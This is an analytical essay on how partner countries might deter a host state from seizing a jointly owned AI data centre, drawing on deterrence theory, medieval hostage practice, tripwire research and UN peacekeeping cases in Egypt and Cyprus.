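# Deterring the Seizure of Shared AI Hardware: Guards, Sanctions and Mutual Hostages

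## What could a host country gain by seizing shared AI hardware?

Shared AI hardware means AI chips and data centres that several countries own or control together. The idea comes from proposals for governments to build a very powerful AI system jointly, so that no country controls it alone. No frontier AI site is publicly known to work this way. Anyone planning one faces the problem that the hardware has to be in some country's territory.

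Suppose nine countries have paid for a data centre, and all nine must consent before it starts a large job. One of them, the host, owns the land, the road to the gate and the power line, and has a barracks an hour's drive from the building. The other eight, its partners, are far away. A seizure happens if the host sends in soldiers and takes sole control against the agreement. The partners would like to know in advance whether fear of their response would deter the host. That depends first on what the host would gain.

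### Chips, buildings and weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI system. A data centre supplies the chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, reports in *AI data centers* that the largest use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who can read them can copy them and run the system on other chips.

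A host that seizes the chips gains computing power for its own purposes, if it can operate them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the first two buildings of a cluster in Abu Dhabi at the equivalent of 253,000 H100s (an H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick), with a capital cost of $7.6 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the worldwide total delivered at the time of the database's launch at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, so a site of this size would hold less than 2 per cent of that total. That is a large amount for one country to gain at once, but far too little to outcompute everyone else.

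The chips also lose value in the host's hands, because spare parts and newer generations would still have to come from abroad and might not come at all. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that H100s are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal. Hardware left in place still depends on cooling systems, transformers and generators, and the loss of any of these can take a large cluster offline. The host probably runs the local grid, so it is better placed than an ordinary thief to keep the hardware running. The building adds little beyond saved construction time.

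A host could also steal a copy of the model weights. The partners would still have the original, but they could not get the copy back by retaking the building. A host that already has chips of its own could use the stolen weights even if the partners destroyed the data centre the same night. It would not get the researchers who trained the system, or the next version of it, so the weights would lose value over time, though perhaps slowly if the system is good enough to help build its own successor. Weights are hard to protect from a determined state in any case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting them may be impossible without a government's help, and in a seizure the thief is itself a government, with the building inside its borders.

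Seizing the site would also deprive the partners of whatever they used it for. If it held much of their joint capacity, the host's relative position would improve even if the chips weren't running.

### Splitting the keys

Engineers can divide control of the hardware so that no country can use it alone. Under multiparty control, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it, starting a frontier training run requires several cryptographic signatures. Each government holds a key, and the chips will not run the job unless enough keys approve it. This is a technical lock, a device or code that stops the hardware working without the partners' consent. After a seizure, however, the host has the lock along with the chips, has its own specialists and no inspectors, and can risk ruining some hardware while it learns to break the lock. Aarne and Petrie (2025),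 who favour such locks, concede in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that physical defences are much harder to verify than code and that existing ones may prove insufficient when the stakes are this high. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that requiring chips to renew their authorisation makes stolen hardware less useful over the long term but is not meant to give perfect security. A lock therefore lengthens the breakout time, the period a host needs after a seizure before it can put the hardware to its own use, but nobody can say with confidence whether by weeks or years. The delay may also depend on what the host wants, because retraining on seized chips means defeating the protection on a great many of them, while Aarne and Petrie think that getting a model out may require compromising only one.

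### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete design for a shared project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He presents the details as a best guess that is almost certainly wrong in places.

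The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, and large companies could buy in later. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

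Votes follow equity. The United States holds 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent is reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and the remaining 23 per cent is for sale, though companies that buy it get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so Washington could take them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The second condition may do most of the work. If the reserved and unsold equity carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of the 67 that remained, or 78 per cent, and would pass the first test unaided. It would still need five other founders to pass the second. (The draft treaty text attached to the note leaves the second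 condition out, which looks like an oversight.)

Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. MacAskill argues that this would make the United States more likely to join, and that electricity is generally cheaper there. He also warns that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. To guard against this, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, which they could use to block a takeover or retaliate against one. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders, or six countries out of nine, agreed. The American part would count for no more than New Zealand's.

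The second safeguard applies only "if technically feasible", a condition that may be hard to meet. A system has to use its weights to run, so the protection must hold inside working chips, half of them in the country it is meant to restrain. The design also increases what the host could gain by seizing the project's data centres. If members do stop frontier training elsewhere, its partners would have no comparable effort to fall back on, apart from the half of the hardware outside the host's borders.

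### The Gulf campuses

Today's nearest equivalent is in the Persian Gulf, where American companies are helping to build very large AI sites under a foreign government. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. The project is led by G42, an Emirati firm closely tied to the state: Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls it, is the national security adviser and the Emirati president's brother. In exchange for advanced chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Terms under discussion in 2025 would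 have allowed the UAE to import 500,000 top chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for US companies building there, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

Delivery has been slower than the announcements. Bhakta (2026), in *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*, reported that in May 2026 Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the US had approved only a fraction of the chips and none had arrived. On 8 December 2026 Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that two buildings meant for the first 200 megawatts were complete, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the facility was entering its commissioning phase. Epoch AI expects a full gigawatt in early 2028. The other four gigawatts will probably be built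 elsewhere in the country. Reuters' sources said Emirati officials began planning to spread out the later phases after Iranian missiles and drones hit data centres in the region, though G42 maintains that work is going to plan. Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its state-backed firm Humain has announced a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's company and, with Nvidia, a first deployment of around 27,000 chips starting in late 2026, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

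The Abu Dhabi site is only loosely comparable to a jointly controlled one, because it involves two governments rather than nine and no published arrangement gives each a key. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. A seizure there would therefore mean shutting out the American user, ignoring American conditions, and perhaps keeping any models on the machines.

The United States' leverage over the site comes mostly from its control of the chip supply. A US rule of July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets the Emirati government and approved firms receive advanced chips without a licence. Two Emirati AI companies on the approved list must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay on the list. G42 has agreed to build a monitoring system that lets US officials check who is using its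 clusters, and its executives have reportedly explored selling a majority stake to American firms, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. These measures give the United States much more control over future shipments than over chips already installed.

The host country also has leverage, which grows with each data centre built there. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites, host states may acquire "structural leverage" over US technological and economic decisions, which they could use in a diplomatic dispute and which would be hard to undo because moving is so expensive. They would not need soldiers, since local law may already let a government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* adds that cheap energy is making the Gulf states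 "increasingly indispensable" to AI expansion, as American grids and permits fall behind demand. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment went furthest, saying in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025) that Gulf states could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers "or even try to seize control of the chips".

These are only warnings about what a host could do. The Brookings paper sets out a research agenda and leaves the likelihood of each danger to later work, and Winter-Levy was speaking in an interview. Neither points to an actual threat by a Gulf government. Still, the Emirati case shows a host bargaining over the terms of access while the machines are being installed on its land, and a seizure would be an extreme form of that bargaining.

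### Punishment and denial

Much of the technical work on shared control leaves open what happens after tampering is detected. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on detection and assume that some kind of retaliation will then deter tampering. But a host that seizes the hardware openly is not trying to avoid detection, so deterring it depends almost entirely on that assumption being right.

Deterring someone means persuading them that the drawbacks and risks of an act outweigh its benefits. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) credits Glenn Snyder, writing in 1961, with the standard division between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens a loss after the act, so a host country that seized a data centre would have its exports stopped. Denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for example by ensuring that the chips would not work after a seizure.

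Punishment has to outweigh what the host gains from the seizure, and the host has to believe that the partners will impose it after the hardware is gone, when doing so costs them money and may bring nothing back. This is a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because its maker will later gain by breaking it. Denial depends less on the host believing in the partners' resolve, since it reduces what the host can gain, but it has to keep working for as long as the hardware is worth having.

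Partners could make four kinds of threat, some of which combine denial and punishment. They could post guards from several countries at the site. A force strong enough to hold the building is denial, while a small one is a tripwire. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) distinguishes a tripwire from denial because it is meant to trigger retaliation. Partners could also agree on sanctions in advance, which is punishment. They could hold something the host values on their own territory, to keep or destroy if the host breaks the agreement, and let the host hold something of theirs. Or they could threaten to disable or destroy the seized hardware. That would punish the host through the loss of an asset worth billions, and it would also deny the host the use of what it seized, provided the partners acted before anyone had copied the weights.

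## When does a threatened loss outweigh the gain from seizing?

A host that considers a seizure has two kinds of loss to set against the gain. It would lose whatever the partnership would otherwise have gone on supplying, such as new chips, spare parts and a share of what the hardware produces. That loss is close to certain, because the partners only have to stop. It might also suffer a punishment, which somebody has to decide to carry out. Call the gain G, the forfeited cooperation F, the loss that a punishment would inflict L, and the chance that the partners carry it out p. Seizing does not pay as long as

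G < F + pL

Suppose the hardware is worth 100 to the host, the cooperation is worth 40, and punishment would inflict a loss of 100. If the host thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of punishment, it expects to lose 40 + 70 = 110 by seizing, so it leaves the hardware alone. At 50 per cent, it expects to lose only 90, so it seizes. The expected loss equals the gain at 60 per cent.

All these quantities are the host's own estimates, so partners who fully intend to punish a seizure will still fail to deter it if the host doubts them. The formula also assumes that a government weighs expected gains against expected losses. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding work of deterrence theory, Schelling (1960) makes much the same assumption and concedes that the results may be a caricature of real behaviour. A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind without the hardware might seize it even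 when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain.

Denial lowers the expected gain from seizing, which is the left side of the inequality. If a technical lock leaves the host only an 80 per cent chance of ever using the chips, the expected gain falls to 80, and a 50 per cent chance of punishment is then enough to deter seizure.

The partners can try to increase the right side by threatening something worse. Schelling saw no upper limit in principle to what one can threaten, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works, but he allowed that a threat can be too awful to believe. Doubling L to 200 gains the partners nothing if the host's estimate of p halves. Sanctions can deter even if they hurt the partners more than the host, though the host then has more reason to doubt them. A driver who threatens to ram an old car with a new one may well succeed if the owner of the old car believes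 the threat.

### The value of continued cooperation

F is the most dependable term on the right because it doesn't require the partners to have courage. According to Schelling, many agreements hold only because each side can see future deals that it would lose by cheating now. He adds that the parties can create such a future by dividing one large exchange into small ones. For example, if two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays too, they can take turns paying small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

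Partners could deliver chips in the same way. If they send ten lots of equal value, a host that seizes after the third lot gains three and forfeits seven. After the seventh lot, it would gain seven and forfeit only three, so punishment would have to make up the difference between F and G. The partners can postpone this shortfall by always having another generation of chips due for delivery.

The threat of ending cooperation fails if everyone knows which delivery will be the last. The economist Lester Telser studied agreements whose only penalty for cheating is that the other side walks away. As Williamson explains in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), such an agreement unravels if the number of transactions is finite and known. Nobody has a reason to comply in the last transaction, so nobody has a reason to comply in the one before it, and so on back to the start. A host that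 expects the seized hardware to give it everything it would ever need from its partners is already at the last transaction, so it has no reason to comply either.

### Punishments that arrive too late

The inequality leaves out time. A punishment counts only if it takes effect before the host can use the seized hardware, or if the hardware cannot undo it. Suppose the same host faces a 70 per cent chance of punishment, but the loss of 100 builds up evenly over ten months, as it might under a trade embargo. If the breakout time is four months, and the working hardware then lets the host escape the rest of the embargo, only 40 of the 100 counts. The expected loss from punishment is 70 per cent of that, or 28. Adding the 40 that the host loses whether or not it is punished gives 68, so the host seizes the hardware. Even if punishment were certain, the total would be only 80.

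The prize undoes a threatened loss if it lets the host escape that loss, for example by providing an AI system good enough to design substitutes for the embargoed goods or disable the weapons that the partners meant to use. Wealth that only helps the host bear the loss doesn't count, because it is already part of G. The prize won't restore a demolished port, but it may give the host something the partners want, which the host can trade for access to a frozen bank account. The same test applies to F, since a host that can soon replace its partners' chips forfeits only a few months' use of them.

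Schelling put the same requirement on nuclear deterrence. He argued that two nuclear powers that leave their cities undefended have in effect exchanged their whole populations as hostages, but that the comparison holds only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back by attacking first. His later *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), observes that a hundred million deaths would be useless in stopping a Soviet attack, especially if the United States meant to inflict them all afterwards. A threat of punishment therefore works only if it deters the attack beforehand.

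Locks and punishments therefore help each other. If a lock lengthens the breakout time in the example from four months to nine, 90 of the 100 counts toward the expected loss, which comes to 103. The host then decides not to seize the hardware, and the partners don't have to threaten a harsher punishment.

### Hostages in medieval treaties

When F is too small and sanctions are too slow, the partners need a loss they can inflict quickly. One old solution is a hostage, something valuable to one party that another can destroy or keep if the first breaks a promise. Schelling notes that ancient rivals with no court to appeal to exchanged hostages, much as they drank wine from the same glass to show that nobody had poisoned it. He later called hostages "the power to hurt in its purest form". A hostage works only by frightening the giver in advance, since killing one does not defend a border or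 recover stolen property.

Medieval rulers routinely used hostages to secure property, debts and peace, as Bennett and Weikert explain in *The State of Play* (2016), a survey of the scholarship. The arrangement was often closer to a long-term social contract than to a modern kidnapping. The giver voluntarily handed over the hostage, typically a son or another relative. A boy who grew up at a rival's court might still have friends there after he returned home, so a hostage could add to F as well as to L.

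Hostage holders seldom carried out the threat. The publisher's summary of Adam Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012), the main modern study, describes broken agreements as common and executions as rare. According to *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times*, by the history blogger Beach Combing (2012), Kosto found about thirty killings in some 1,500 cases, or 2 per cent. But p is the chance of punishment after a breach, and many of those 1,500 agreements must have been kept. If one in five was broken, holders killed hostages after about a tenth of the breaches. The true proportion is unknown, but it was probably low.

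Holders also had options short of killing a hostage. Bennett and Weikert mention hostages who were starved or mutilated by their keepers, including those the future King Cnut disfigured after their people broke faith with his father. They also cite an argument that in early Anglo-Saxon England the loss of honour was a greater threat than physical harm. These losses were smaller than death but perhaps more likely.

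The case of Diarmait of Leinster shows how much depended on the people involved. Diarmait gave his son to Ruaidrí of Connacht as a hostage and then rebelled against him. Ruaidrí warned him that he was risking the boy's head. When Diarmait rebelled again, Ruaidrí sent him the head, according to Beach Combing.

In 1152 John Marshal, besieged at Newbury, gave his son William to King Stephen of England as security for a truce that was meant to end in surrender. John used the truce to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen did not kill him. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, thinks Stephen overestimated how much the boy was worth to his father, which in the terms used here means L was too small. Beach Combing attributes the outcome to Stephen's reluctance to kill a child, which means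 p was too small. John's contempt may also have been an act, since a giver who has broken the agreement has good reason to pretend that he does not care about the hostage.

A low probability of punishment, p, can still deter if the threatened loss, L, is very large. With a gain of 100 and forfeited cooperation of 40, a one-in-ten chance of punishment is enough if the loss exceeds 600. Some medieval fathers may well have valued a son held hostage that highly, but a modern government is unlikely to value a bank deposit so much. Partners who hold ordinary assets as hostages therefore need a much higher p than medieval kings seem to have achieved.

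### What makes a good hostage

A host may have its own reasons to offer a hostage. The economist Oliver Williamson showed this for commercial contracts in a 1983 paper, "Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange". In his model, a manufacturer can build a specialised plant for a single buyer. The plant is cheap to run but useless for anything else, so the manufacturer bears the loss if the buyer cancels.

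In an example that fits his equations, the plant costs 10 for each unit ordered, and production costs another 30. The buyer will value the unit at anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely, but learns the value only after the manufacturer has built the plant. Without a hostage, the manufacturer has to charge 50 to break even, because the buyer will cancel half the time. If the buyer posts a hostage worth 10, which goes to the manufacturer on cancellation, the price can fall to 40, and the buyer goes ahead seven times in ten. The buyer's expected benefit rises from 12.5 to 14.5, after subtracting the hostages it sometimes loses.

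The host corresponds to Williamson's buyer. Partners who feel safer will install more hardware on the host's land, or ask for less in return, so the host may benefit from giving them a hostage. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a host that breaks the agreement gets a working data centre, whereas Williamson's buyer merely walks away from a plant that is worth nothing to anyone else.

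The first requirement is that the giver values the hostage and the holder can verify this. Schelling remarks that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her. A hostage with a market price avoids part of this difficulty, though the holder cannot tell from the price how much a government would mind losing it.

The hostage should also be of little use to the holder, so that the holder is not tempted to keep it. Williamson illustrates this with a king who has to send one of two daughters as a hostage and loves them equally, and who should therefore send the ugly one.

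This second requirement has drawbacks. In the manufacturing example, the hostage works best when the holder values it fully, because it then compensates the holder for the wasted plant. A hostage that is worthless to the holder provides no compensation and no selfish reason to carry out the threat, which may be part of why medieval kings so rarely did. Money has the opposite problem, because the holder will be too willing to take it. Possible solutions include giving the forfeited asset to a third party or having someone other than the holder decide on forfeiture.

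The speed of forfeiture matters because of the breakout time. A hostage that the partners can reach only through years of litigation is little deterrent. Some commercial arrangements make forfeiture almost immediate. Williamson quotes the economist Benjamin Klein on franchise chains that rent premises to their outlets on short leases. An outlet that cheats loses its franchise, has to move, and loses whatever it spent on the shop and cannot recover.

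Finally, the giver must not be able to withdraw the hostage quietly before breaking its promise. Schelling imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia for a year, with each new group arriving before the old one left, so that some children would always be there. He thought this would remove any chance of an American nuclear attack, though he was less sure that the Russians would be convinced. A host planning a seizure would likewise want to bring its assets home first. If it can do so only openly, its partners at least get a warning.

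### The holder who invents a breach

A party that gives a hostage risks losing it to a dishonest holder. Williamson describes how a party to a contract can deliberately cause a breach while complying with the letter of the agreement, either by withholding information the other side needs or by cooperating so grudgingly that the work fails. A supplier might also falsely claim to have made an investment, then use a technicality to collect the hostage. In a shared data centre, the partners could delay an important software update, declare the host in breach for missing a safety deadline, and keep its deposit.

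Deterrence weakens if the host fears losing its hostage even when it behaves well, whether or not that ever happens. Schelling points out that a threat works only if its target also believes that complying will spare it the pain. Suppose the host expects a 70 per cent chance of losing its hostage if it seizes the hardware, and a 20 per cent chance of losing it even if it behaves well. Only the difference of 50 percentage points gives it a reason to behave. On the earlier figures, the deterrent shrinks from 110 to 40 + 50 = 90, which is not enough.

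A holder can also abuse a hostage without alleging any breach. Under the Treaty of Norham in 1209, William I of Scotland handed his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John of England, who displayed them at court to show his dominance over their father. They were supposed to marry John's sons, but neither did, as Weikert recounts in a separate study of the princesses. Both married men who only later became earls. These marriages may have let the English crown reward loyalty while giving up little, but they could easily have looked like an insult to the Scots. John broke no rule against killing hostages, yet William got much less than he had bargained for.

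Williamson's remedies are knowledgeable arbitrators and mutual exposure, in which each side has something at stake. Arbitrators help most when the disputed event is easy to observe. They can easily establish whether soldiers have entered a building, but a dispute over whether a host has cooperated "in good faith" could last years. Under mutual exposure, a holder that invents a breach risks losing a hostage of its own.

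### Carrying out the threat

Once the host's soldiers are inside the building, the partners face the commitment problem. Schelling distinguishes a threat by the fact that the person making it does not want to carry it out, either before the event or after. He suggests the word "warning" for the easier case in which that person would want to act anyway, as a landowner would want to call the police on a trespasser. In the harder case, someone threatens to blow up both himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion knows he will not do it unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

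After a seizure, the host and the partners share an interest in finding an excuse to avoid the punishment, and any vague wording in the agreement will make that easier.

A partner can change its own incentives by staking its reputation on punishing the host. Suppose it loses 30 by punishing. It will go ahead if it would lose more than 30 elsewhere by backing down, perhaps because other allies would stop trusting its promises to defend them. Schelling shows with a table of payoffs that a self-imposed penalty has to exceed the temptation to back down, and that a smaller one is simply a loss to whoever accepted it. A reputation for keeping one's word is valuable when similar questions will come up again, so it is worth less if the seizure might settle who dominates from then on.

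A threat is more believable when it is divided into small penalties, because the partners can show early on that they will carry them out. In Schelling's example, someone who might kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step towards it. Partners could similarly fine the host a fixed amount for each day it turns inspectors away. If the agreement punishes only an outright seizure, the host can also proceed in small steps. It can delay the inspectors, then replace the foreign technicians, then put its own guards on the gate, all without triggering the penalty.

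The more drastic answer is to remove the partners' choice. Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible and tying the threat to visible acts rather than intentions, even if the line is somewhat arbitrary. For example, a rule might transfer the host's deposit if inspectors cannot enter the site for 72 hours, whatever the reason. Snapback applies the same idea to trade by restoring suspended sanctions automatically unless there is a decision to stop them.

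An automatic rule is weak if the people who can switch it off might be persuaded to do so. Schelling notes that a contract with a third party often just moves the negotiation, because the other side can offer to pay the third party for a release. He suggests making such deals with many parties, so that buying them all off becomes too expensive, or giving the decision to someone whose resolve nobody doubts. He cites proposals from the 1950s to give European governments nuclear weapons because they might retaliate where Washington would hesitate. Partners in a data centre could similarly give the decision to whichever country had most to fear from a seizure. Schelling also found it remarkable that nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and sovereign governments can still repeal most of what they sign.

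An automatic rule can also trigger by mistake, for instance if a flood closes the road to the site and inspectors cannot get in. Once Schelling allows for error, the harm a party would suffer by carrying out its threat matters again, and a party that would suffer badly may prefer not to make the threat. This favors automating small, reversible penalties and leaving grave ones to people. The host will then discount the grave penalties because people may lose their nerve, and it will discount the reversible ones if it expects the hardware to help it reverse them.

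## Would guards from several countries deter a seizure?

Partners who doubt that they would punish a seizure can station their own guards at the site. The guards could delay the host's soldiers, raise the alarm, and disable the equipment before the host reaches it. They could also put themselves in harm's way, so that the host cannot take the building without hurting citizens of countries able to retaliate. Delaying the host and disabling the equipment are forms of denial. Putting foreigners in harm's way is meant to raise p, the host's estimate of the chance of punishment.

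### How many guards each job needs

Raising the alarm takes few people. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about five people, allowing for leave. If each of the eight partners in the nine-country example wanted one of its own citizens in the control room at all times, 40 people would be enough. The host could cut their phone lines and jam their radios, so they should report at fixed times, and their governments should treat a missed report as an alarm. Observers add little if a column of soldiers drives up to the gate, because that is hard to hide anyway. They are more useful against a host that takes over in small steps, because they will notice that a foreign technician has had his pass revoked or that strangers have started work on the racks.

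Disabling the equipment also takes few people, if engineers have installed a fast way to do it and the guards have authority to use it. The guards then need to hold a locked door only until they finish. US Marines at American embassies have a similar job, which includes delaying attackers while staff destroy secret papers. When militants stormed the embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the Marines held them off long enough for staff to burn and shred many documents, but not all. Iranians later pieced shredded pages back together, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days.

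Delaying the host for longer takes many more people. The host can keep sending soldiers from a barracks an hour's drive away, but it wants the chips intact and so cannot simply shell the building. A hundred guards behind thick doors might therefore hold out for some hours. That delay helps only if the guards use it to disable the equipment or a relief force is on its way. To hold the site for weeks, the partners would need air defences, a supply route and thousands of soldiers, and few governments would admit a foreign army of that size to guard a data centre.

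When guards deter an attack by being in harm's way, their nationality matters more than their number. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling used the example of the Allied garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to stop the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die", he wrote of its soldiers, and he thought their deaths would leave the United States no graceful way to stay out of the war. A tripwire force like this is the cheapest kind of guard that might deter an attacker, and political scientists have recently begun to test whether such forces work.

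### Do tripwires work?

Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that small deployments do not deter, for two reasons. First, soldiers' deaths may not create much demand for war. The United States eventually withdrew its forces from Beirut and Mogadishu after attackers killed peacekeepers there in 1983 and 1993, and neither withdrawal caused a public backlash. Second, an attacker may hope to take the ground before help arrives, which strategists call a fait accompli. A war to retake it then looks long and costly, so the defender may accept the loss even if it is angry.

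Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, stressing that it had to be quick so that the Americans would not have time "to come to their senses".

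The United States went to war when North Korea invaded that June, so its resolve was real. The tripwire still failed to deter the invasion because Stalin thought speed would make that resolve irrelevant. Partners in a data centre could likewise be right about their own willingness to punish a seizure and still lose the hardware.

Korea is only one case, and Reiter and Poast do not say that the American withdrawal was enough by itself to cause the invasion. Another possible cause is a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, seemed to leave South Korea outside the line that America would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. Their other main case is weaker because it is a counterfactual. They argue that Germany would not have invaded Belgium in 1914 if a large British force had already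 been there. They also cite archives indicating that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there had no attack to deter.

They recommend sending enough troops to change the local balance of power. That was feasible in South Korea, where American troops stood beside a friendly army. It would be harder at a data centre, where the only army nearby belongs to the host, the country the guards are meant to deter.

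Survey experiments have tested the claim about public anger more directly. Ward and Musgrave (2018), in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea...*, showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of imaginary scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features, including the number of American troops in the victim country. Having either a few thousand or tens of thousands of troops there raised support for intervention by about three percentage points, and an alliance treaty raised it by about five. The chance of success and the expected American casualties mattered far more. Support was roughly 15 points lower when the operation would probably fail than when it was almost certain to succeed, and about 17 points lower when participants read that more than 10,000 Americans would be killed or wounded rather than several hundred.

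That experiment did not tell participants that American troops had been attacked. Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, ran two further experiments that did, and found that such attacks raise support for escalation only modestly. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours fewer American commitments abroad, introduced the work as showing that tripwires are misguided. Musgrave and Ward conclude only that people should be less confident in tripwires until there is more evidence.

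A later survey tested how much deaths increase support for retaliation. In July 2024 the polling organisation NORC asked 2,000 members of the American public and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on a US aircraft carrier in the South China Sea. Vandenbroeck reports that 51 per cent supported a counterstrike when nobody had died and 57 per cent did when the attack had killed 250 sailors, a difference of six points with a margin of error of three. Most of the support came from the attack itself, which is mildly encouraging for partners because it suggests that a seizure might anger people even if nobody died.

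Six points would make little difference in the example from the last section, where the hardware was worth 100 to the host, the forfeited cooperation 40 and the punishment 100. Suppose the host put the chance of punishment at 50 per cent without guards, and that public support translated directly into government action, a generous assumption about the tripwire's effect. Guards would raise the chance to 56 per cent and the expected loss to 96, so the host would still seize the hardware.

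Other scholars view tripwires more favorably. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that an attack on even a small force stirs nationalism at home, which makes it hard for the government that sent the force to back down. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) found that, among American allies since the Second World War, deterrence failed less often when a larger share of US military capability was on the ally's own territory. Forces stationed only nearby were associated with more failures. This supports putting people at the site rather than near it, but the finding concerns military capability, so it does not show that a token guard would deter a seizure.

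Guards may also reassure the partners more than they deter the host. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg argue in *Trivial Tripwires?* (2022) that allies look for the ability to fight as well as the will, so a token force does not reassure them much either. Partners would be wise to share that scepticism, because if they install more chips on the strength of having their own guards at the site, the host will be more tempted to seize the hardware.

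All of this research concerns troops who protect a friendly country from an outside attacker. In a seizure, the attacker is the country hosting the guards, and its population may well support the seizure. That probably makes it harder for the governments that sent the guards to win public support for intervening. ELAC's *A Matter of Principle* (2026), a summary from an Oxford institute that studies the ethics and law of war, describes research in which American support for intervention rose significantly when the local population consented to it, even if the mission was cheap and likely to succeed.

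### Egypt asks the guards to leave

The host may not need to attack the guards. After the Suez war of 1956, the United Nations stationed a force in Egypt to keep Egyptian and Israeli troops apart. Israel refused to allow the force on its side of the line, so it could stay only with Egypt's consent. By May 1967 the force had about 3,400 soldiers from seven countries.

On 16 May an Egyptian general asked the UN commander to pull his men back from the border. Egyptian troops moved up to some of the UN posts, and on 18 May Egypt formally asked for the whole force to leave. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, agreed the same day. His critics thought he should have delayed. A decade earlier, Egypt had promised to act in good faith on the force's presence, and U Thant's predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld, took this to mean that Egypt would not expel the force before it had finished its task. U Thant answered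 that the force could not stay in a sovereign country against its will. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied many of the soldiers, had in any case made clear that they would respect Egypt's wishes.

Egypt later ordered the Canadians out ahead of everyone else because it considered their government hostile. War began on 5 June, while much of the force was still waiting to leave, and about fifteen of its soldiers died in the fighting.

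A guard drawn from several countries is therefore weaker in one way than a single country's guard, because the host can press each contributor separately to leave. Once two or three have agreed, the rest may be too few to do the job. Egypt also faced no immediate penalty for withdrawing consent. It had nothing on deposit with the UN, and the only evidence of its promise was a vague text whose meaning lawyers could dispute.

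### UN troops hold Nicosia airport

Seven years later a UN force did keep an army out of a valuable site. Turkey invaded Cyprus on 20 July 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. Turkish and Greek Cypriot forces both wanted Nicosia's international airport. On 23 July UN peacekeepers, who had been on the island since 1964, took over the airport with the agreement of both sides' local commanders and declared it a UN-protected area. Turkey's government then disputed the arrangement, and its troops looked ready to attack.

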